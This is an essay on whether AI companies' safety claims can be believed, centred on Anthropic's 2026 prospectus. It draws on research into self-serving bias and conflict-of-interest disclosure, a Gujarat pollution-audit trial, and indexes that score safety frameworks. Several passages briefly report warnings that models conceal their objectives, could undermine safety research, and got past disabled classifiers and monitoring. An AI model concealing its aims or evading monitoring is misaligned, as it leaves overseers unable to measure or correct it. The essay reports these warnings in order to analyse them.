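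Some of the warnings directly concern self-assessment. According to Nolan, Anthropic says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Because Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that work. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also admits that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release, and that it may fail to identify a capability it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes another warning, that some capabilities may be discovered only after release.

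This is very different from "very low, but not fully negligible". It doesn't directly contradict the risk reports, because investors need to know what could go wrong over many years, whereas a risk report covers particular models at a particular time. But an investor who read only the prospectus and a customer who read only the launch announcement could get very different impressions.

The website The State of AI argues that people should believe Anthropic's prospectus more than its earlier talk about existential risk, because that talk had no consequences for Anthropic, whereas a company is legally liable for the risk factors in its prospectus. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that before a company lists, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, may ask it to substantiate its business claims or expand its discussion of risks.

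However, a company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a danger that materialises than for listing a remote one, so its lawyers include every danger they can think of. In the terms of the Bayesian example, Anthropic would probably have warned of many of these dangers whether or not it thought them likely, so the warnings shouldn't change anyone's estimate very much. The SEC doesn't vouch for them either. The cover of the prospectus carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

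The wording also needs care, because NDTV Profit describes a warning that automated classifiers and monitoring systems may be "inadvertently disabled", when a setting had already disabled both on the contractor platforms.

The warnings do not seem to have deterred investors much, though nobody knows what they would have paid without them. The shares sold for more than the planned range of $70 to $78, opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Perhaps buyers had already heard the warnings, or perhaps they reasoned that they could lose no more than they paid for the shares.

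### Do leaders understate the danger, or overstate it?

One accusation against AI executives is that they play down danger to sell models and shares. Mowshowitz makes a version of this charge about Anthropic's prospectus. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its own willingness to pay for safety. That would be strange if the company wanted only to look virtuous, but it makes more sense if the prospectus is written for shareholders.

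On the second view, warnings about danger work as advertising. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful, and warning that AI in general might go badly wrong implies that customers should buy from the company that worries most. The State of AI makes this argument about Anthropic and adds that the company's safety reputation helps it recruit staff, citing the researcher Jacob Coxon as an example. Such a reputation is valuable when every competitor wants to hire the same few thousand people.

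The two charges are compatible. A company would profit most by describing AI as a grave danger to humanity and its own current product as safe. Anthropic's statements roughly fit this pattern. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the company rates the risk from its own models as "low". But a sincere person could say both, because most of the danger may come from future models or from less careful companies.

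The content of the warnings is a better test of whether they are marketing. A company that talked about danger only to sell its products would describe how powerful its models are and keep quiet about its own mistakes. Some of Anthropic's warnings do make its products look powerful, such as those about what hackers could do with them. But a bank is unlikely to become more eager to buy Claude after learning that Anthropic may be losing the ability to measure whether Claude is aligned. Disclosing the July intrusions and the broken classifiers is even worse advertising. If these disclosures also count as marketing because they make the company look candid, then nothing the company said could be evidence against that explanation.

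Critics also accuse AI company leaders of exaggerating danger to shape the rules. In October 2025, David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the state to write rules that suit one's own company. Amodei replied a few days later that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies. This is a decent answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't show that the law burdened Anthropic much, since the company was already publishing a safety framework before California required one.

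Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is open to the same suspicion, because a slowdown might help Anthropic commercially. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used it to work on alignment. If Anthropic were ahead, a critic could say that it wanted to preserve its lead. Mowshowitz thinks it had lost ground to OpenAI that quarter, so the critic could say instead that it wanted time to catch up. Since critics could accuse Anthropic of self-interest in either case, the accusation is not evidence of Amodei's motives. A request from Anthropic for rules that bound its competitors but exempted some of its own practices would be more damaging.

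### Telling self-interest from belief

A safety claim can be true even if the company has a bad motive for making it. The listener needs to know whether the company would have made the same claim if it were false, and there is some evidence on this.

Some executives wrote about AI safety before they had shares to protect. Amodei and Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, both worked at Google Brain when they co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before they founded Anthropic. The paper is about accidents in machine learning, not human extinction, but it is hard to explain as marketing for Claude. People with less to gain have also warned about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about its dangers. Agreement from people like him supports the executives' warnings, but it doesn't show whether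 a particular company's safeguards work.

A company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its speeches when those actions would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, where it largely won in August and lost before a divided appeals panel in September. Few companies would start such a dispute for publicity, so the refusal is evidence that executives mean what they say about how people should use the models, but it is much weaker evidence about their risk ratings.

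Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This costly delay is good evidence of sincerity if the company feared what the model might do to other people. It is weaker evidence if the company feared that somebody would steal the model, because a purely selfish company would delay for that reason too.

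The founders sold very few shares. This may indicate that they expect the company to prosper, since insiders who privately think a company is doomed should sell. But it isn't evidence about whether they expect human extinction, because cash would be no more use to them than shares if everyone were dead.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences would also help. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second listener can sometimes make cheap talk more honest, because a statement that pleases one listener may annoy the other. If Anthropic tells regulators that danger is close, shareholders hear it too. This only works if both audiences hear the same message. In a passage of the prospectus that The New Republic quotes, Anthropic admits that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". A researcher could check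 whether people who sign up for Claude get the same warning.

The drafts of Anthropic's prospectus allow a similar comparison. Anthropic submitted the first one confidentially on 1 June 2026. The National Law Review compares such drafts with the final version to see what a company added or removed, mainly in its financial disclosures, and somebody could do the same for safety warnings. If Anthropic strengthened its warnings soon after its models broke into real systems in July, its statements were following the evidence. If the warnings hardly changed, they were probably standard legal text. Questions from SEC staff might also have prompted some changes, so the comparison would need their letters.

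Willingness to let others check is perhaps the best evidence, because the unravelling argument begins to apply again here. A credible outside check helps a company that believes its own safety claims and could hurt one that doubts them. A company might also refuse because an inspector could see trade secrets or slow down the work, so refusal doesn't prove guilt. But once some companies let outsiders see their records, the others' refusal becomes harder to excuse.

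Amodei responded to these suspicions on the day of the listing. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and will remain under human control, and he argued that the money from the offering makes this easier. He may be right about the money, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The promise is also easy to make, and the company will decide how much confidence is enough. A better test would be whether Anthropic holds back a finished model while a competitor releases a similar one and takes its customers.

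## Experiments and surveys on self-judgement, trust and auditors

Amodei promised that Anthropic will take as long as it needs to be confident that its systems are safe. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people become confident of things they would like to be true, and economists have tested what happens when someone else checks. Most of their participants were students or online volunteers, and the largest trial described below studied pollution auditors in India. Hardly any of this research involved AI companies, so applying it to their executives and auditors is an inference. That inference is weaker still for some well-known findings that failed to replicate.

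### Fairness and the person who benefits

In 1979 David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people with no money at stake to imagine two workers doing the same job. One worked seven hours for $25 and the other worked ten hours. People who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for the longer day, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was fair.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments in which pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist was demanding $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what the judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then they tried to settle for real money. Students playing the motorcyclist expected larger awards than students playing the driver, although both had read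 the same file.

The experimenters then varied when the students learned their roles. When students knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. So the bias seems to arise during the reading, when people give more weight to the evidence that helps them. A company's safety testers are like the students who knew their roles beforehand, because they know whom they work for before they see any test results.

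In a lab experiment, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4% when students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Warning them about the bias did much less, because they assumed it would affect their opponent but not them. If this carries over to AI companies, a release committee would benefit more from writing out the best case against release than from a training course on bias.

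Babcock and her colleagues also studied real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which rely partly on comparisons with similar districts. They asked each side which districts it considered comparable. Average salaries were about $700 higher in the unions' lists than in the boards', and strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more. This is perhaps the closest parallel to an AI company choosing which benchmark to report, because each side could support its position through its choice of comparison, without inventing any salaries.

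The replication record is decent but not perfect. Hippel and Höppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment on computers. Pairs again settled less often when they learned their roles early, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. Their Bayesian analysis, which measures how far new data should shift belief between competing explanations, shifted most of the belief to the hypothesis of no effect. They attributed this to the smaller effect they observed under tight laboratory control. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the bias than for its size.

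### The bias blind spot

The students who expected only their opponents to be biased showed what psychologists call the bias blind spot. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three studies of this effect. People rated themselves as less prone to various biases than other people. In one follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective after reading how that bias could have affected them. In another, participants thought that a peer who explained away a test score was biased, but saw no bias in their own similar explanations.

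*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. According to the British Psychological Society, it was the first direct replication of a study with nearly a thousand citations. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect in psychology. They also claimed fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, which the original study had not found, but this gap was smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Bias Blind Spot*, although the main finding was clearly replicated.

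Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that vanity only partly explains why people see less bias in themselves than in others. People know their own thoughts directly but have to judge everyone else from outside. To check themselves for bias, they can therefore search their own minds for a wish to cheat, find none, and conclude that they judged fairly, even though most bias can't be detected this way.

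This matters for a leader who believes that a system is safe because the people building it mean well. A chief executive who honestly examines their own motives and finds only good ones learns something about what they consciously want, but very little about whether they read the last test results too generously. They learn nothing about whether someone left a safeguard switched off by mistake, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

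The same research should make critics careful. If people readily see bias in others, a critic will suspect an executive's motives whether or not the executive has misjudged anything. Pronin and her colleagues did not show that people are usually wrong when their opponents think they are biased.

### Wanting to look fair, and feeling entitled

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, studied people who want to appear moral without giving anything up. His participants had to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger, one that earned raffle tickets and one that was dull. The experimenters suggested that flipping a coin would be a fair way to decide, and left each participant alone with a coin.

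Of the people who chose to flip a coin to decide who got the better task, between 85% and 90% gave it to themselves. With a fair coin, about half should have lost, but only 10% to 15% accepted the worse task, so roughly three-quarters of the losers must have ignored the result or found a reason to flip again. People who flipped the coin still rated their decision as more moral than did people who took the better task without flipping.

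In two further studies, Batson, Thompson and Chen's *Moral hypocrisy* found no support for two possible explanations of those high ratings. One was that the honest winners accounted for them, and the other was that the cheats had just not been thinking about social standards. Most of the experiments in this series had only a few dozen participants each.

The coin resembles a safety test that a company runs on its own model in private. If the model fails, someone may decide the prompt was badly worded and rerun the test. This is often right, since tests do have faults. But a team that looks for faults only after a failure will pass more models than it should, and will feel it was fair because it ran the test. An outsider could detect this by counting how often the company reran tests that its models had passed.

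In a separate study of moral hypocrisy, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported in 2007 that people forgive a selfish act more readily when a member of their own group commits it. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue"*, tested this on 610 Americans in arbitrary groups and 606 Democrats and Republicans. FORRT lists the replication as failed. This weakens the idea that staff at an AI company will excuse a colleague's lapse just because the colleague is one of them, but it doesn't affect Batson's coin experiment.

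Critics of AI companies might cite moral licensing, the idea that people who have just behaved well feel free to behave worse. On this view, a company that has published a long safety framework would then take more risks because it felt it had earned the right to. *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three studies of this effect. In the first, participants who had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to prefer a man for a stereotypically male job. In the second, participants who could first choose a woman or an African American for one job were more likely to reject a member of the same group for another. In the third, people who had shown they were unprejudiced voiced a politically incorrect opinion more freely, even to an audience that didn't know about their earlier behaviour.

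Many similar studies followed. In 2015 Irene Blanken and her colleagues pooled 91 of them and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The published studies reported larger effects than the unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had been less likely to publish weaker results.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in *Licensing via Credentials* by using a registered report, in which reviewers accept a study's plan before anyone collects data. They repeated work by Monin and Miller and, according to FORRT, found no support for a consistent effect. Chambers (2024), who handled the review, titled his recommendation *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

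*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, started from the prediction that licensing is stronger when other people are watching. On that view, people who misbehave after a good deed are drawing on the good reputation it earned them, rather than privately excusing themselves. AI companies build their reputations in public, so the effect might still apply to them. But the evidence is too shaky to conclude that publishing safety commitments makes a company careless, and the case against relying on a leader's good intentions doesn't depend on that claim.

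### When the adviser admits an interest

Disclosing what a speaker has to gain may not be enough for listeners to correct for unreliable self-judgement. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict of interest, and that disclosing the conflict can make the advice worse. Anthropic's prospectus makes this kind of disclosure by describing its founders' shares in detail.

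Their experiment used jars of coins. One participant, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held. Another, the adviser, could look closely and send a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed high. When advisers gained from high guesses, the estimator knew this in half of the cases. The table gives the average figures, rounded to the nearest dollar.

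| What the adviser earned money for | Advice | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led the estimators to guess $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the guesses ended up higher than they would have been without disclosure.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up, examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. They may expect the listener to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, just as a company might add 10 points to its safety score because it expects the public to subtract them. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. The first explanation looks safer, since moral licensing has replicated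 poorly.

Other laboratory experiments have found more favourable results for disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. They write mainly about medicine, where they think conflicts of interest remain dangerous even after disclosure. A sincere safety researcher with $40 million in shares is surely more like a doctor than like a participant who knowingly lies about the contents of a jar. But Cain has argued this since his own experiments in 2005, and the researchers who found the favourable results might describe the disagreement differently.

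Competition may partly make up for the failures of disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar version of the experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI companies do compete for clients, but a reputation for honest advice depends on clients eventually learning whether the advice was accurate. Customers may never learn whether "very low" was the right rating for a risk of sabotage.

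Research on how people read statements about AI has focused on labels. For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels that certify an AI system as trustworthy. The labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. Scharowski and colleagues recognise that this benefit depends on a genuine audit behind the label. The result also gives companies a reason to want the label whether or not they can pass the audit.

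*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on whether labels make readers more sceptical. In it, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The message moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't change how much the message persuaded them. This doesn't repeat the result with the jars, because the labels were about who wrote the message rather than what its author stood to gain. But it is another case in which readers accepted information about a source and then hardly used it.

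### What people tell pollsters

In surveys, by contrast, people are suspicious of AI companies. The polling company Verasight questioned 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. According to its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Another 15% thought they were meant to do both equally, and 33% did not know enough to judge.

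In a Verasight survey, 89% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest systems. The same share supported requiring companies to have these systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Four in five would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

These figures probably overstate how firmly people hold the view. The four answers to the disclosure question, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so the published results have no category for people without an opinion. The question also doesn't mention possible drawbacks, such as a later release or a more expensive product. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, it let them answer that they weren't familiar enough with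 the situation. Of all respondents, 56% gave that answer, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

People agree much less about who should do the checking. In a survey by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that tracks public views of business, the most popular choice among people who use AI daily was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, but only 23% of them picked it. The 89% is therefore not a mandate for one particular kind of auditor.

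Morning Consult, another polling firm, surveyed 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026. According to its *The AI Trust Report* (2026), the survey mainly measures trust in AI brands by asking whether people trust each one "to do the right thing". That wording mixes safety with privacy, prices and politics. A marketing site called Mythos, which is also the name of an Anthropic model, reports a broader result from the survey, that 63% of Americans trust AI only a little or not at all. By contrast, ContentGrip's *Public trust in AI rises as media sentiment turns more sceptical* reports a survey by the media-analysis company CARMA in which trust was rising, although 59% of respondents said that companies exaggerate their use of AI. Companies that sell communications services have an interest in such findings, and exaggerating how much AI a company uses is a different fault from exaggerating how safe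 the AI is.

The polls are hard to reconcile with the coin-jar experiments unless people are more sceptical in general than they are about particular claims. Someone can tell a pollster that AI companies serve themselves and then take most of a specific, well-written system card at face value. A researcher could test this by giving readers the same safety statement with and without a note on what its author stands to gain, then asking how much risk they think the model poses.

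### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most people in the Verasight poll wanted independent evaluators, but independence depends partly on who picks and pays the evaluators. A large trial in Gujarat, India, measured how much this matters.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

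Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements alone would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years in a sample of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest, and the plants had to accept them. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also back-checked a random 20% of readings by visiting unannounced, usually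 within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

These measures support one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would keep hiring lenient auditors. And a randomly chosen auditor who was paid too little would have to skip measurements to avoid losing money.

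Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke. In back-checks, 59% of readings were above the limit. The auditors' invented numbers clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously clean.

| Readings just below the particulate limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
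|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still misreported, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported more pollution, and reported more truthfully, at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. This is the most useful result for judging AI companies' claims, because it largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted better auditors.

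Average pollution from the plants then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also affect the average. The estimate drops by a third to a half if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

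Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This was because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a plant was just over. Plants responded to honest audits when a bad result could bring a penalty, which fits Bovens's view that accountability needs consequences as well as information. Even excellent auditors might change little at an AI company that faces no penalty for a bad report.

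The trial tested the measures as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but it had no control group because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Around 30% of plants under either system submitted no audit in a given year. The old market was also so corrupt that almost any serious reform might have improved it, whereas nobody has shown that AI evaluators sell favourable reports for less than the cost of testing. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation disciplines auditors better in concentrated markets, but add that reporting in such markets in the United States has still not been reliably honest.

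Gujarat kept the reform, and in 2015 the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the assignments. J-PAL, the four economists' research network, presents this as a success. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but warned that the effects could fade in the longer run if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

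An AI company could not copy the scheme by itself, because its central feature is that the company does not choose or pay its own auditor. A regulator or an industry fund would have to do that instead, from a much smaller pool of qualified evaluators than Gujarat's 34 audit firms. Back-checks would work for some claims. For example, a second team could rerun a sample of the tests of whether a model gives dangerous answers about biology, and large differences in the results would need explaining.

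They would work less well for the claim that a model has no hidden aims. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get nearly the same number, but two careful evaluators could honestly disagree about a model's aims. Paying evaluators to agree could even do harm, because each would earn more by guessing what the other would report than by following up an unusual result.

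## Studies that score what companies publish

Researchers who study AI companies usually can't repeat the companies' tests, but they can compare the published documents with a list of what they should contain. Several groups now do this and score the results.

These studies start with a rubric, which breaks a broad expectation such as "protect your models from theft" into questions that a grader can answer. The researchers then collect evidence, most of it public, and two or more people mark each company on each question. Some studies also let companies supply information or dispute their marks. Each of these choices can change a score substantially.

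### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to report publicly on the models' limitations, and to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments.

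The wording of the commitments made them difficult to score. One speaks of "empowering trust and safety teams" without explaining what would count. Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a test for each. To pass the indicator on trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two graders scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

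The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

The graders initially agreed on 363 of their 480 decisions, and then discussed the rest with their co-authors. About half of the final marks were yeses, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 240 decisions, so the initial agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The graders blamed much of the disagreement on the vague commitments, which is reasonable, but a gap of a few points between two companies is still very weak evidence of a real difference.

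A single judgement can also change a headline figure. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The whole difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the introduction among the companies that scored zero.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them. Many companies earned these points because they made no images or sound. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a company with nothing to mark could get 13% of the total score from them, as much as Apple scored overall.

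A low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the indicators for weight security. The others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

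The White House set up no way to check the commitments, which left companies free to judge themselves. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find security flaws, but didn't say whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic published a page listing what it had done on each of its commitments. The page gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept every commitment.

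### Disclosure rises, then falls

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety. Its 100 indicators concern the data and computing power that went into a company's main model, how the company tested it, and who uses it. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

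The fall is partly due to stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to meet. The sample also changed. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had agreed to report on themselves, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13.

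But harder marking can't easily explain why some companies fell so much further than others. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. Mistral was one of the six companies that didn't submit a report in 2025, which may account for part of its fall, but Meta did submit one. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, which had one of the highest scores in 2025, no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

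The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is fairly good evidence that outsiders can change what companies publish. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, often because the researchers had asked for it. But the improvement was easy to reverse. The five Frontier Model Forum members scored in the 2025 edition all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

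The index measures disclosure, not model quality, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reminded Brazilian readers in October 2026, when the third edition was still current. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's. One indicator covers whether companies disclose how much of the test material was already in the training data. This directly affects whether test results can be believed, because a model that has seen the answers may look more capable than it is. No company disclosed this adequately.

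### How firm are the safety frameworks?

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Only a few companies had published frameworks at the time. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, marked 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

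Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Vague wording helps explain why the scores are so low. The graders expected a framework to state the most risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion, because the frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The graders also gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

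It may be unfair to expect a young industry to match aviation, which has learned from decades of crashes. Stelling and colleagues say that the low scores may be natural and that their standard is aspirational. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion, and the result was 54%, three times the median. That figure is probably a little high, because picking the highest of 12 marks also picks up the graders' most lenient mistakes, but it still weakens the argument that no company could do better.

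G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which the paper discloses. The paper also prints the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks, so readers can check whether G42 got special treatment.

The bigger weakness is that the study scores companies' promises, not their conduct. It gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed companies' wider safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind could therefore have raised its score by wording its commitments more firmly, without changing its conduct. Companies also revise their promises, and Anthropic has since rewritten the May 2025 policy that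 the study scored.

### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including news reports, benchmark results and survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

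Anthropic came first with a C+. The table shows these grades alongside the results of the other two studies. Google's figures in the last three columns are for Google DeepMind.

| Company | Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues, safety frameworks | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
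| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |

The summer 2025 edition had also given Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, so the three leaders' grades hardly moved in a year when models became much more capable. OpenAI's latest fall is almost meaningless, because its average was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The same score appears as a C+ in one place in the report's text. xAI's grade fell further, and the company failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. But the institute had added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, so not every change in a grade reflects a change at the company.

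The rubric also reflects what the institute thinks companies should do. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that statement in good faith and still test its current models carefully.

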